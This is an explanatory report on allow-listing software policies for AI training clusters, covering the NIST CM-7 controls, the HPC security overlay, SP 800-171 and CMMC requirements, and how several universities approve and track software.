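# Allow-by-exception software policies on AI training infrastructure

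## What an authorised software list is, and what runs on a training cluster

An authorised software list is a record of the programs that may run on a computer system. Under an allow-by-exception policy, also called allow-listing or, in older texts, whitelisting, the system blocks every program that is not on the list. This is the strictest form of least functionality, the principle that a computer should offer only what its job requires. The policy suits a machine that runs the same few programs for years. It is harder to apply to AI training clusters, which are large groups of servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), because their users write, compile and install new code every day.

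A researcher wants a new data-loading library for tomorrow's training run. With one command, the Python package installer fetches it from a public registry, along with a dozen other libraries it depends on, some already compiled to machine code. The cluster also holds the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Someone or something must decide whether the library may run on that cluster: the researcher herself, an administrator who reads her request next week, or enforcement software that looks the files up in a list. Waiting a week would delay the experiment or lead her to look for a way round the rule, but if every request were approved, the list would provide no protection.

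### Control CM-7 and its enhancements

The usual reference text for such policies is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its fifth revision. Each safeguard, or control, has a code and may have numbered enhancements that add to it. CM-7, the control for least functionality, requires an organisation to define a system's "mission essential capabilities", configure the system to provide only those, and prohibit or restrict whichever functions, ports, protocols, software and services the organisation specifies. An AI laboratory could truthfully list "running experimental code" as an essential capability, in which case CM-7 without enhancements would rule out very little.

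The enhancement CM-7(1), periodic review, requires the organisation to search the system at set intervals for unnecessary or insecure software and services, and to disable or remove them. NIST considers these reviews especially important while an organisation is moving from an older technology to a newer one and has to run both. CM-7(2), preventing program execution, does not require an authorised list, despite its name. An organisation can meet it by switching off features that start programs automatically, by limiting who may approve a program, or by enforcing the terms of a software licence.

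Under CM-7(4), deny-by-exception, the organisation lists the programs it forbids and lets everything else run. Under CM-7(5), allow-by-exception, it lists the programs it permits and blocks everything else. Both require the organisation to review its list at an interval it chooses. A deny list lets software that nobody has yet considered, such as the researcher's library, run until someone objects, while an allow list blocks it until someone approves. Maintaining a deny list means keeping up with all harmful software, while maintaining an allow list means keeping up only with what the organisation's own people need. The allow list is clearly less work in an office, but it may not be on a research cluster.

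CM-7(5) refers to "software programs" but does not specify how finely to divide them. NIST notes in the accompanying discussion that an organisation may break a program down into modules, scripts, drivers, libraries and kernel functions (the kernel is the core of the operating system) and monitor each level. The organisation may also limit an entry to particular versions or a particular source, and may verify programs either before they run or when the system starts. One organisation can therefore list the Python interpreter but none of its modules, while another lists every Python module. Both can claim to operate an allow-by-exception policy, although the two policies block very different things.

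The next three enhancements deal with software whose origin is in doubt. CM-7(6) requires the kinds of user-installed software that an organisation specifies to run in a confined physical or virtual machine with limited privileges, so that malicious code does less damage. CM-7(7) allows machine-executable code that comes with little or no warranty, or without its source code, to run only in a confined environment and with the approval of a named person or role. CM-7(8) prohibits the same kind of code, with exceptions only for compelling operational needs and with the approval of the authorising official, the senior manager who accepts a system's risk. NIST applies this to open-source software too, noting that it carries no warranty. Most machine-learning packages are open source and arrive already compiled, so a laboratory that took CM-7(8) literally would need exceptions for most of what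 it runs.

A separate NIST volume sorts the controls into baselines, standard sets for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CM-7 itself is in all three. CM-7(5) is in the moderate and high baselines, along with (1) and (2), while (4), (6), (7) and (8) are in none. A deny list therefore satisfies no baseline, and confinement is optional. The related control CM-11, which calls for rules on what users may install, is in every baseline, but CM-14, which requires a system to refuse to install chosen components without an approved digital signature, is in none. When NIST last revised the catalogue, in August 2025, it changed neither CM-7 nor the baselines.

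An organisation that finds CM-7(5) unworkable has to replace it with a compensating control, a different safeguard of comparable strength. NIST allows this where the prescribed control is technically infeasible, costs too much or harms the organisation's work. The organisation has to explain why it could not apply the original control and how the substitute meets the need, and it has to accept the remaining risk. Confinement, as described in CM-7(6), is an obvious candidate on a cluster because it lets unlisted code run while limiting what that code can access.

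NIST leaves the review interval for the list blank, and FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, fills it in. Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*, a vendor's copy of the FedRAMP High requirements, gives the interval as "at least quarterly or when there is a change", and Cloudaware lists the same wording for FedRAMP Moderate. A quarterly review takes little work, but on a system where researchers install packages daily, reviewing the list at every change is continuous work for a person or an automated tool.

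### How a list recognises a program

Each entry on a list must identify a program by some property that the enforcement software can check. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares the common properties. The choice of property largely determines how much work the list creates.

The simplest property is the path, the folder in which a file sits. An entry for a folder covers everything in it, so updates need no new entry. But anyone who can write to the folder can put a malicious file there, and it will run. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a path weak on its own but stronger where only administrators can change the folder's contents. On a cluster, that is true of the system directories but not of researchers' own directories, where the new library is likely to be installed. File names and file sizes are weaker still, because an attacker can reuse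 a name and pad a file to the right length.

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, regardless of its name or location. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a sound algorithm an attacker has no practical way to build a different file with the same hash. Every software update also changes the hash, so administrators have to add the new hash to the list and remove the old one. Legitimate software stops working if they are slow to add new hashes, and versions with known security holes can still run if they are slow to remove old ones.

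Digital signatures ease the first of these chores. A publisher signs its files with a secret key, and the enforcement software checks the signature against the matching public key. A list entry that names the publisher rather than one file stays valid through updates until the publisher changes its key, and an imitator would have to steal or misuse that key. But such an entry allows everything the publisher has signed, including products the organisation does not want and old versions with known flaws. When Sedgewick and colleagues wrote, many publishers did not sign their files at all. An organisation can also sign software with its own key, so that the signature shows the organisation's approval as well as the software's origin.

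The last common property is the software's source. A list may allow anything from a particular server or network location, so new versions from that source don't need a new entry. To get their own file accepted, an attacker has to place it on the source, and how hard that is depends on who can publish there. The rule offers real protection when the source is an internal server controlled by three administrators, but little when it is a public registry where anyone with an account can publish.

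Sedgewick and colleagues judge that combining signatures and hashes generally gives the most accurate control, but warn that the upkeep can be a heavy burden. They also describe a common shortcut, which is to designate a program, such as a patching service, as a trusted updater whose files go on the list automatically. This works well when the updater fetches only files that someone has already checked. If the cluster's operators made the Python package installer a trusted updater, the researcher's library would run immediately, but so would anything else someone could get the installer to fetch.

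The first version of a list comes either from vendors' records of their own files or from a scan of a clean machine, one that no ordinary user has touched. The machine needs to be clean because any malware already on it would go on the list too. Servers in a cluster usually start from a common image that administrators build centrally. A fresh copy of that image works well for the scan, but it contains nothing that researchers add later.

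### Audit mode and enforcement

Most enforcement tools can run in two modes. In audit mode, the tool lets unlisted programs run and records that they did. In enforcement mode, according to Sedgewick and colleagues, the tool can respond to a program on neither an allow list nor a deny list by blocking it, letting it run, or asking a user or administrator to decide. Asking is of little use on a cluster, where a job may start on a thousand machines overnight with nobody available to answer.

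Audit mode is mainly for the period before enforcement, when administrators learn what the list would have broken. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend such a trial and want it to include software updates, since a tool that administrators have to switch off to install a patch is probably the wrong tool. A mistaken refusal does more harm on a training cluster than on a laptop, because large training runs usually have thousands of GPUs working in step, and the whole job can stall if one server refuses to load a library. That risk is a good reason for a long trial, but it may also tempt administrators to stay in audit mode permanently, which would leave the tool blocking nothing. Investigators who find a malicious file on one machine can still search the audit records for the same hash on all the others.

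In the guide, Sedgewick and colleagues consider allow-listing most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload. They strongly recommend it where the risk is high enough for security to outweigh unrestricted use, and they expect it to need dedicated staff. A cluster that holds valuable weights is centrally managed and at high enough risk, but its workload is not consistent, so it only partly fits this advice.

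### Four zones and seven layers of software

A training cluster is a kind of supercomputer, or high-performance computing (HPC) system. The NIST guide *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides HPC systems into four zones and includes AI training among their uses. NIST has since adapted CM-7(5) for these systems in its HPC overlay.

Users enter through the access zone, which contains the login servers and the servers that move data in and out. It is the only zone connected directly to outside networks. Guo and colleagues identify downloading outside code as one of its risks, since users can bring in malicious content without knowing it. The researcher's installation command most likely runs here. The zone's servers resemble ordinary office servers, so ordinary security tools work on them.

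The management zone contains the job scheduler, the configuration database and the system images. It is the easiest zone to keep a list for, because only administrators log in and they control when its software changes. An unlisted program could also do the most harm there, because the zone's services act with high privileges on behalf of every user.

Training happens in the high-performance computing (HPC) zone, on anywhere from a few to tens of thousands of compute nodes. Administrators install the nodes' basic software centrally, and users supply the rest with their jobs. Several users may share the nodes. Guo and colleagues warn that on some systems, a person who gains administrator rights on one compute node effectively gains them everywhere. Nodes also read one another's memory directly for speed, and these transfers can bypass the kernel and the protections it enforces. HPC users may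 value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their work, so performance is also a constraint.

The data storage zone holds the data that jobs read and write, including the saved weights from training jobs. In most HPC file systems, the operating system of each connected machine controls who may read which file, so a rogue machine that connects can take control of all the data. The safety of the weights therefore depends heavily on what runs in the other zones, and an authorised list that covered only the storage servers would leave out most of the risk.

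Guo and colleagues also sort HPC software by whether the vendor, the site's staff or the user maintains it. A single training job uses all three kinds. The rates of change below are rough estimates for an active research cluster, not measurements, and they vary considerably between sites.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually maintains it | Rough rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system image | Supplies the kernel and system tools with which each node starts | Cluster administrators | Every few weeks to months |
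| GPU driver | Lets the operating system and programs use the GPUs | GPU vendor; administrators install it | Every few months |
| Communication libraries | Carry data between GPUs and between nodes | Vendors and site staff | Every few months |
| Container image | Packages a program with the libraries it needs, as one unit | A platform team or the research group | Every few days to weeks |
| Python packages | Supply the training framework and other tools | Outside developers; researchers choose them | Every few days, sometimes daily |
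| Code compiled during the run | Performs GPU operations fitted to this model and this hardware | Nobody; the framework generates it | Every new model or configuration |
| The researcher's own script | Defines the model, the data and the training procedure | The researcher | Several times a day |

The software in the top three rows resembles that of any well-run server, and it changes slowly enough for a list of hashes or signatures to stay current. The software further down changes too fast for a committee to review. A script that its author edits three times each working day changes nearly two hundred times between quarterly reviews.

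One request can also bring in many programs. Guo and colleagues compare HDF5, a library for scientific data files with seven dependencies, with rminer, a data-mining application with 150. Approving rminer therefore means approving 151 pieces of software, each with its own maintainers and updates. Containers make this harder to see, because a list can treat a container image as one entry with one hash. Everything inside is then approved unexamined unless someone inspected it when the image was built. Containers also let users install packages without changing the node underneath. This is a large part of their appeal to researchers, but it means that a check on the node's own image will not detect the new software.

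A software list can authorise a compiler, but it cannot sensibly enumerate the code the compiler will produce during a training run. Frameworks generate this code as it is needed (just-in-time compilation), so it has no outside publisher and no hash that anyone could have recorded beforehand. Some of it may never be written to disk, and Sedgewick and colleagues point out that most allow-listing tools monitor files in storage and do not protect what is in memory.

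The researcher's script is a text file, and the program that runs is the Python interpreter, which reads and executes it. Some tools can permit or block individual scripts. Others can only block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter, which would stop training on the cluster. Once Python is on the list, the latter tools cannot control what Python is told to do, which is one of several limits of file-level blocking.

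### What the policy is for

Operators adopt allow-by-exception policies against four dangers, and the policies suit some better than others. The original target is malware. Antivirus software looks for known malicious files, so it does badly against an attack written for one victim, whereas an allow list blocks any file that isn't on it. Sedgewick and colleagues consider allow lists significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware, and that advantage should extend to any layer of the cluster that the list actually covers.

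The second danger is unapproved tools, which need not be malicious. A researcher may install a remote-access program for convenience, and it may have a flaw that nobody at the site is tracking, or a licence that forbids the use. A list makes these cases easy to catch if someone reviews requests before granting them. Tampered components are harder to catch. A hash reveals any change made to a file after its approval, but if an attacker altered the file before the publisher released it, the signature is valid and the hash matches, because the publisher signed the altered version and the organisation approved it.

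Theft of weights is the danger that most distinguishes a frontier laboratory from an ordinary business, and an authorised list addresses it only indirectly. The list can keep a thief's own tools off the machine, but the thief can copy a file with Python or a standard system command, and both will be on the list. Preventing the theft also requires limits on who can read the weights and where they can be sent over the network. The most likely thieves are insiders and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who pursue one target over a long period. NIST says its baselines do not address either, and expects organisations that face them to add further controls. A laboratory could therefore meet the high baseline in full, including CM-7(5), and still be poorly defended against a dishonest employee.

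When an organisation reports an allow-by-exception policy, two useful questions are which layers its list covers and who keeps the list current. If the list covers only the operating system image and the driver, a researcher will install a new Python library without noticing that a policy exists. If it also covers Python packages, a person or an automated process has to answer her request before the next day's run, and has to withdraw the approval when someone finds a flaw in the version she installed.

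## NIST's overlay for high-performance computing

US agencies start from the same NIST baselines for a supercomputer as for a payroll system. When a baseline fits a type of system badly, NIST can publish an overlay that adapts the baseline's controls to that type. Its overlay for high-performance computing, SP 800-234, covers machines that train AI models as well as those that run scientific simulations. The overlay keeps CM-7(5), the allow-by-exception control, but adds guidance that permits a site to let users run their own software without listing it.

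### Who wrote the overlay and how much it changes

The initial draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), starts with the 287 controls in the moderate baseline and adds one, a limit on simultaneous sessions. It tailors 60 of the 288 and leaves the rest unchanged. Tailoring here means adding guidance on how to apply a control, a discussion of the circumstances, or both, for the whole system or for a single zone. Because the guidance can differ by zone, operators can be strict in the management zone without slowing down the compute nodes.

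Two of the draft's 17 authors work at NIST. The others come from national laboratories (Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia), MIT Lincoln Laboratory, NASA, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, the Ohio Supercomputer Center and the universities of Arkansas and Florida. None is from a commercial AI developer. The draft reflects the needs of shared scientific machines, which must protect many unrelated users from one another. A frontier laboratory must do that too, and must also prevent the theft of its model weights.

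According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page, the comment period ran until 4 August 2025 and the final version came out on 4 May 2026. In the final version, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) tailor 60 controls, the same number as in the draft. The provisions described below come from the 2025 draft and their wording may have changed, so an operator who has to comply should work from the final text. Private companies may use the overlay voluntarily.

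### The controls on user-developed software

Six of the tailored controls cover software that users develop themselves. Guo and colleagues concede that least functionality, the principle behind the basic control CM-7, can be difficult to achieve on a machine with a broad mission and many kinds of user. They recommend user isolation, technical barriers that limit what faulty or malicious software can affect. They also recommend keeping users within the access and computing zones, away from the more privileged management and data storage zones.

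The draft sets a maximum interval of one year for the periodic reviews under CM-7(1). It suggests a shorter interval, such as a quarter, for the access and management zones because they are sensitive and change often. The computing zone, where researchers' code mostly runs, can go a full year without a review, so a service that an administrator enabled for one experiment could keep running there for months afterward.

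Under CM-7(2), which concerns preventing programs from running, the overlay again notes that many sites let users run their own code. It suggests that this code run without special privileges and that operators consider separating different programmes and projects from one another.

The guidance on CM-7(5) covers only the access and computing zones. Depending on the system's mission, a site may let users run software they developed themselves, and a list of explicitly allowed software may be impractical. The guidance does not remove the control, so an operator who relies on the guidance would probably have to explain to an assessor why the mission requires user software and what protects the system instead. In the management and data storage zones, CM-7(5) applies unchanged.

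For CM-11, on user-installed software, the draft separates programs by who can use them and whether they need special privileges. Software on the default path, the folders the system searches by default when any user runs a program, is available to everyone. Users should install software there only if it complies with the organisation's policy. They may install what their work needs in their own space, where they control which collaborators can use it. The researcher's data-loading library would be allowed there, but a program that needed a privileged network port would not.

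SI-10 normally concerns checking the information that a system receives. For user-developed software, Guo and colleagues add that users should follow secure coding practices and acceptable-use agreements. This depends on users being honest and well informed. The University of Technology Sydney, for example, tries to inform its cluster users through an advice page titled *Security*, where staff call the freedom to install software a valuable privilege and warn that attackers are inserting more malicious code into open-source libraries.

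SI-7, which belongs to a different group in the draft, requires checks for unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. Guo and colleagues limit it to system software and exclude whatever users install or manage. They also consider an entire parallel file system too large for regular integrity checks. If an attacker altered a package in a researcher's home directory, SI-7 would not require anyone to compare it with the original.

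The table lists these provisions by zone. Its review intervals are those for CM-7(1). The organisation sets a separate interval for reviewing the list under CM-7(5).

| Zone | What users may install | What administrators decide | Authorised list under CM-7(5) | Review of functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Their own unprivileged software, in their own space | System-wide software and anything that needs special privileges | May be impractical for user software | At least yearly; quarterly suggested |
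| Management | Nothing | All software | Applies unchanged | At least yearly; quarterly suggested |
| Computing | Their own unprivileged software, on nodes that the job scheduler assigns to them | System-wide software and anything that needs special privileges | May be impractical for user software | At least yearly |
| Data storage | Nothing on the servers, though users can keep files there | All software on the servers | Applies unchanged | At least yearly |

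### Whether the list is impractical

In their guidance on CM-7(5), Guo and colleagues conclude that keeping a list of allowed programs may be impractical on systems meant for users to bring in, develop or compile software. Each time a user does so, someone has to add the new program to the list if the site wants it to run, so "the list would need to be updated continuously to track user actions".

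The argument starts from the system's mission, which management partly chooses. A laboratory could separate its exploratory research, where code changes all day, from a long production run that uses one container image on thousands of nodes. A list of exact hashes looks feasible for the production run, although engineers do sometimes have to patch code during a run. The guidance ties the exception to the system's purpose, so it gives little support for dropping the list on every cluster just because one of them hosts experiments.

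The list would need constant updates if its entries were hashes of individual programs. Administrators could instead list the Python interpreter, the compilers, the GPU libraries and the permitted sources of packages, and these entries would stay the same however often a researcher rewrote her script. The argument therefore applies to a list of individual user programs, but not to a list of system software, container images or package sources.

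A coarser list has its own problem with newly compiled code. When a researcher compiles an extension to her training framework, she creates an executable file that matches no entry on the list. The enforcement tool can block the file, which stops her work, or exempt the folder where she compiles, which lets any other program in that folder run too. A central build service that signs its output would avoid this choice, but someone would have to decide what source code the service accepts.

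Automation could also remove the labour that Guo and colleagues object to. A tool could add every new program to the list as soon as a user created it, but the list would then block nothing that a user, or malware acting as that user, tried to run. A trusted updater that fetches unchecked files creates the same problem. A list needs some person or test that can reject a program. That need is a better reason than the workload for not listing users' programs one by one, because it would remain even if updating the list took no work.

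At least one university does require approval for everything. Missouri S&T's *HPC Software Installs* (2026) requires the IT department to review all software on the university's Mill cluster, including programs that users build in their own home directories. Users can submit a collection of software as a single request, which reduces the number of reviews. The policy describes a request procedure, not a technical block. Approval presumably applies to a project or package, since a researcher is unlikely to file a new request each time she recompiles her own code.

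NERSC, the US Department of Energy's supercomputing centre for open research, instead uses deny-by-exception. It publishes a list of prohibited applications and may restrict the account of anyone who tries to use one. UC Davis' *Software Installation* policy encourages users to install what their research requires and holds them responsible for it. These arrangements suit centres whose users intend to publish their results, but they are weaker precedents for a company whose main concern is that a file might leak.

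### What the compensating controls leave exposed

Where a site keeps no list of user software, the draft relies on unprivileged execution, user isolation and zone separation as compensating controls. To see the limits of these controls, suppose an attacker has hidden malicious code in the researcher's new library, and her job loads a saved copy of the weights to continue training.

With unprivileged execution, the malicious code runs with the researcher's rights. It cannot replace the operating system or open files she cannot open, unless it also exploits a flaw that gives it administrator rights. But her job has to read the weights to train the model, so the malicious code can read them too, without exploiting any flaw.

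User isolation protects her work and other users' work from each other. For example, Guo and colleagues require that a GPU's memory be clear of one user's data before the next user receives the GPU. Isolation works better at some sites than at others. At the University of Memphis, jobs from different users run on the same node at the same time, and staff cannot easily rebuild nodes after each job. In its *Security and Privacy* advice, Texas Tech University tells users not to store confidential data on the cluster's shared file systems, "whatever their permissions". An AI laboratory can't follow that advice, because its training jobs need fast access to the weights. Even perfect isolation between users would not help in this example, because the malicious library and the weights are in the same user's job.

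Separating the zones keeps the researcher from logging in to the storage servers. Her job can still use their contents, because the compute node mounts the file system and the saved weights appear there as ordinary files. An attacker who controls her job therefore does not need to break into the storage zone to reach the weights. The separation does protect the storage servers' own software, and the scheduler and system images in the management zone.

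To steal the weights, the malicious code still has to send them out. The draft routes users' connections with external systems through the access zone, where operators can inspect the traffic. Inspection can slow large transfers, so the draft allows operators to inspect a copy of the data while the original continues unimpeded. An alarm may then come only after some of the weights have left. Guo and colleagues also warn that the large flows into and out of an HPC system can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. On a system that moves huge data sets every day, a copy of the weights might not stand out. Limiting which outside addresses a job can contact would do more to prevent this theft than isolating users further from one another.

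The draft's logging priorities also add to the computing zone's exposure. The management zone has the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with data storage and computing at the bottom. The computing zone, where users are allowed to run unlisted programs, may therefore have the least detailed records of what those programs did. Limiting logs there makes sense for performance, since thousands of nodes can each record the same event. But a site that doesn't restrict users to listed programs is less able to block an attack, so it would benefit from better records.

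Malware scanning has similar limits. Guo and colleagues consider real-time scanning of running processes the most effective method and periodic scans of large file systems often infeasible. They also rely on the computers users connect from, which must be protected under the organisation's policies, to scan data before it reaches the cluster. Under Texas A&M University's *Security Agents Decision Chart*, for example, laptops and desktops must have a device management system, the Elastic security agent and a tool that manages administrator rights. Some also need data loss prevention software, such as those that handle critical data or are taken outside the United States.

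Texas A&M University treats servers as a separate category. Under the chart, a special-purpose device, such as a kiosk, needs the same agents as a laptop if users can install applications on it. If they cannot, its owner may ask for an exception. Letting users install software therefore leads to more monitoring of a kiosk, whereas in the HPC draft it is a reason to relax the list. Agents on laptops would also miss the library in this example, because it goes straight from the public registry to the login server.

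The three compensating controls are reasonable protection for a machine with many users and moderately sensitive data. They limit the damage one user's software can do to everyone else, which is the main risk at most of the authors' institutions. They offer much less protection for weights that a user's job can legitimately read. For systems that handle model weights, the SL5 draft standard, a proposal for frontier laboratories, takes the opposite position from the overlay on CM-7(5).

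### NIST's other drafts for AI systems

NIST is also planning overlays for AI. It began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, and renamed it in October 2026 after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. The last is the closest to a training cluster. NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, and the page, last updated on 20 October, lists no later draft.

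Guo and colleagues review an existing baseline to find which controls fit badly in each zone. They name the protection of AI models as one purpose of the overlay but tailor no control specifically to weights. The AI overlays will instead cover components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. If such an overlay were written for systems that already had the moderate baseline in place, CM-7(5) would apply without the HPC guidance on user software. A laboratory that applied both overlays to one cluster would have to decide whether researchers' code was still exempt on nodes that held weights.

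A third NIST project may settle that question. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with conventional HPC systems and plan to use SP 800-234 to develop security guidelines for the AI centres. Their draft, a joint effort with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. They find that the access zone does far more in an AI data centre than in an HPC system. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the threats they identify include insiders, compromised suppliers and tenants who share the same infrastructure.

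The safeguards in Mondaq's summary include least-privilege access, continuous verification of users and devices, human approval for steps such as putting a model into production, and confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from other software on the same machine. Confidential computing could protect weights from another tenant or a dishonest administrator, but not from the malicious library in the researcher's job, because that library runs inside the shielded area and can read them.

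## University clusters under US defence contract rules

NIST's overlay is voluntary for universities, but defence contracts that involve controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is sensitive but not secret, usually require them to meet another NIST standard, SP 800-171. Purdue University uses both documents. Under its *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* (2026), administrators follow the overlay on all the university's HPC systems, and research with CUI must also meet a separate university standard.

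According to *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from CASC, an association of academic computing centres, universities with Defense Department and NASA contracts have had to comply with that standard since 2018. In January 2025, the National Institutes of Health extended the standard to systems that hold its controlled-access genomic data. More than half of CASC's members responded by upgrading an environment they had built for health records. These are typically large research universities with heavy workloads in genomics and generative AI, so the standard now affects some clusters that train models.

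### Whether a deny list is still enough

Requirement 3.4.8 in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, published in 2020, lets an organisation choose between a deny list and an allow list. The choice is older than Revision 2. *UF Research Vault (ResVault) System Security Plan (SSP)* (Deumens and Stricklin, 2018), written for the University of Florida's restricted research environment, places both CM-7(4), the deny list, and CM-7(5), the allow list, under 3.4.8.

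*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, Revision 3 (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), no longer lets organisations use a deny list instead of an allow list. Under requirement 03.04.08, an organisation must identify the programs authorised to run, implement a "deny-all, allow-by-exception policy" for running them, and review and update the list at a set interval. The requirement changed because NIST derives the standard by trimming the moderate baseline, which now contains CM-7(5) (allow-by-exception) but not CM-7(4) (deny-by-exception).

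The allow list also covers more in Revision 3. Ross and Pillitteri withdrew 3.4.9, which required organisations to control and monitor user-installed software, because they considered it covered by 03.04.08 together with the requirements on least privilege and continuous monitoring. They also split 3.4.7, on nonessential programs and services, between 03.04.08 and the general least-functionality requirement.

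Revision 3 still leaves a university considerable discretion. The university sets the review interval if the agency does not. In non-binding discussion, Ross and Pillitteri accept that an organisation may enforce its policy on user-installed software by procedure as well as by automated means. They also let an organisation record an enduring exception in its security plan for a specialised system that cannot meet a requirement, such as an industrial controller, medical device or machine tool. A university could cite NIST's view that a list can be impractical on an HPC system, but it would still have to persuade the agency or assessor that its cluster counts as such a system.

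### What a CMMC assessor asks for

The Defense Department checks its contractors' compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 2 of CMMC, the usual level for CUI, uses Revision 2. A defence contractor can therefore still choose a deny list in late 2026, even though NIST has replaced the text that allows it. The University of North Texas System wrote its own Revision 2 standard in October 2025 for projects where CMMC applies (UNT System, 2025). NIH asks for Revision 3 but accepts Revision 2, so a university with both defence and NIH projects can use Revision 2 for both.

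Under NIST's assessment guide for 3.4.8, an assessor checks whether the organisation has a policy stating which kind of list it uses, whether the list specifies the software it allows or forbids, and whether the organisation has put the policy into effect. The assessor may examine the list and its review records, interview the people who maintain it, and test the mechanism that enforces it. On a cluster, convincing evidence would include the security plan, the current list, a sample of completed software requests and a demonstration of what happens when a user starts a forbidden program.

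Revision 2 has 320 such assessment objectives, and Revision 3 has 390. NIH currently accepts a plan with dates for the requirements a centre has not yet met. CMMC is stricter, because a contractor cannot postpone a five-point requirement and still receive a conditional certificate. Requirement 3.4.8 carries five points, the maximum, so a university with no working software policy would fail the assessment even if it met every other requirement.

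The Defense Department is introducing CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. Under the published schedule, Phase 2 begins on 10 November 2026 and makes certification by an outside assessor a condition of many Level 2 contracts. The remaining phases follow in November 2027 and November 2028. Certificates last three years. CASC cite government estimates of $104,670 for an outside assessment and $37,196 for a self-assessment at a smaller centre, and $117,768 and $48,827 at a larger one. These figures exclude the cost of building a compliant system. A centre that enters an inaccurate score, for example by claiming that a policy is working when nobody applies it, also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

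### From a request form to an installed program

SP 800-171 applies only to the parts of a system that handle CUI and the parts that protect them. Universities therefore tend to build a small restricted environment and leave their main cluster outside it. At the University of Florida, the main cluster is HiPerGator, and under university policy CUI goes to a separate environment called HiPerGator-RV. Researchers there work inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The university's service description, *HiPerGator-RV (ResVault)*, calls these machines "secure and pre-approved". UFIT Research Computing, which runs both systems, planned a CMMC Level 2 assessment of HiPerGator-RV for 2026, according to its *HiPerGator-RV Security Overview*.

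Suppose the researcher from the earlier example joins a defence-funded project at Florida and needs a commercial simulation program. If the project is export-controlled, it first needs a technology control plan, which names its equipment and participants. Under UFIT Research Computing's *Procedures for Regulated Data on HiPerGator-RV*, the principal investigator, who leads the project, then opens a support request listing the software, operating system and computing resources the team needs. The team therefore has to list much of what it needs before she has run anything. This works for a simulation with known tools but poorly for exploratory machine learning, where researchers often find out what they need halfway through.

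The University of Virginia publishes more about how it approves additional software. Its restricted environment consists of virtual machines called Ivy and an attached cluster called Rio. Projects with CUI must use isolated Ivy machines and cannot access Rio. According to UVA Research Computing's *Ivy and Rio Secure Environment*, each machine comes with a standard set of programs, and users can have others from a pre-approved list installed on request. The university's information security office reviews anything else for security and regulatory compliance, and staff install what it approves. Only the principal investigator can make the request, according to UVA Research Computing's *General Usage*, and the centre does not guarantee that it can install everything.

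Staff also have to check the licence. San Diego State University's computing centre, SDSU HPCC, accepts software if it is free for academic use or the research group has bought a licence. It supports only floating licences, which any node can borrow from a central server, because a licence tied to one machine is little use when the scheduler decides where a job runs. Florida installs a separate copy that only the paying group can use. At Purdue University, an export-control office also screens software, because export law can cover a program even when it does not cover the data.

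Staff then build the program and, ideally, test it. At San Diego State, computational scientists investigate and test software before they release it to users. For Florida's main cluster, UFIT Research Computing's *HiPerGator Usage Policies* warns that staff have not thoroughly tested every application and may not be able to fix a fault immediately. The times these centres publish vary with the kind of work.

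| Step | Where | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a technology control plan | HiPerGator-RV | Several weeks, sometimes months |
| Training and signatures for the team | HiPerGator-RV | A week to several weeks |
| Preparing a virtual machine | HiPerGator-RV | Longer if the software is specialised |
| Installing a simple library or tool | HiPerGator | Usually a few days |
| Installing a complex application | HiPerGator | Paid consulting if it takes staff more than four hours |
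| Installing straightforward software | San Diego State | Within days |

Most of the delay in the restricted environment comes from approving the project, rather than approving its software. Once a project is running, a request for a simple tool may not take much longer than on an ordinary cluster, but a request for unfamiliar software could take considerably longer if it needs a security review.

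Universities publish much less about removing software. Revision 3 requires them to review and update the list, and Purdue's HPC standard calls for annual security reviews and audits, which would be a good time to do it. For each program, a reviewer would need to know whether the project that requested it is still active, whether the licence has lapsed, and whether anyone has found a flaw in the approved version. The original support ticket can provide some of this information if it records who asked, who approved and which version they approved. Without an owner to ask, administrators tend to leave old software in place because removing it might break somebody's work.

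### One recipe, many versions

A large cluster has too many programs for users to find them by browsing folders. Florida's main cluster has more than 2,000, according to UFIT Research Computing's *Research Computing Apps and Modules*. Most centres organise them with environment modules, often through a tool called Lmod. A module is a small file that gives the location of one version of one program. When a user types "module load" and a name, Lmod adds that version's folders to the list of places her session searches for programs and libraries. Unloading the module removes those folders from the list.

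Modules let incompatible versions of the same software share a machine. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Modules and Software* (2013), which staff have updated since, shows a user loading Python 3.12.5 and then Python 2.7.16 on the same cluster. Researchers need old versions because a newer one may change a default setting or a rounding step and give a different answer. A scientist reproducing a three-year-old result or continuing a long series of simulations needs the software that produced the earlier figures.

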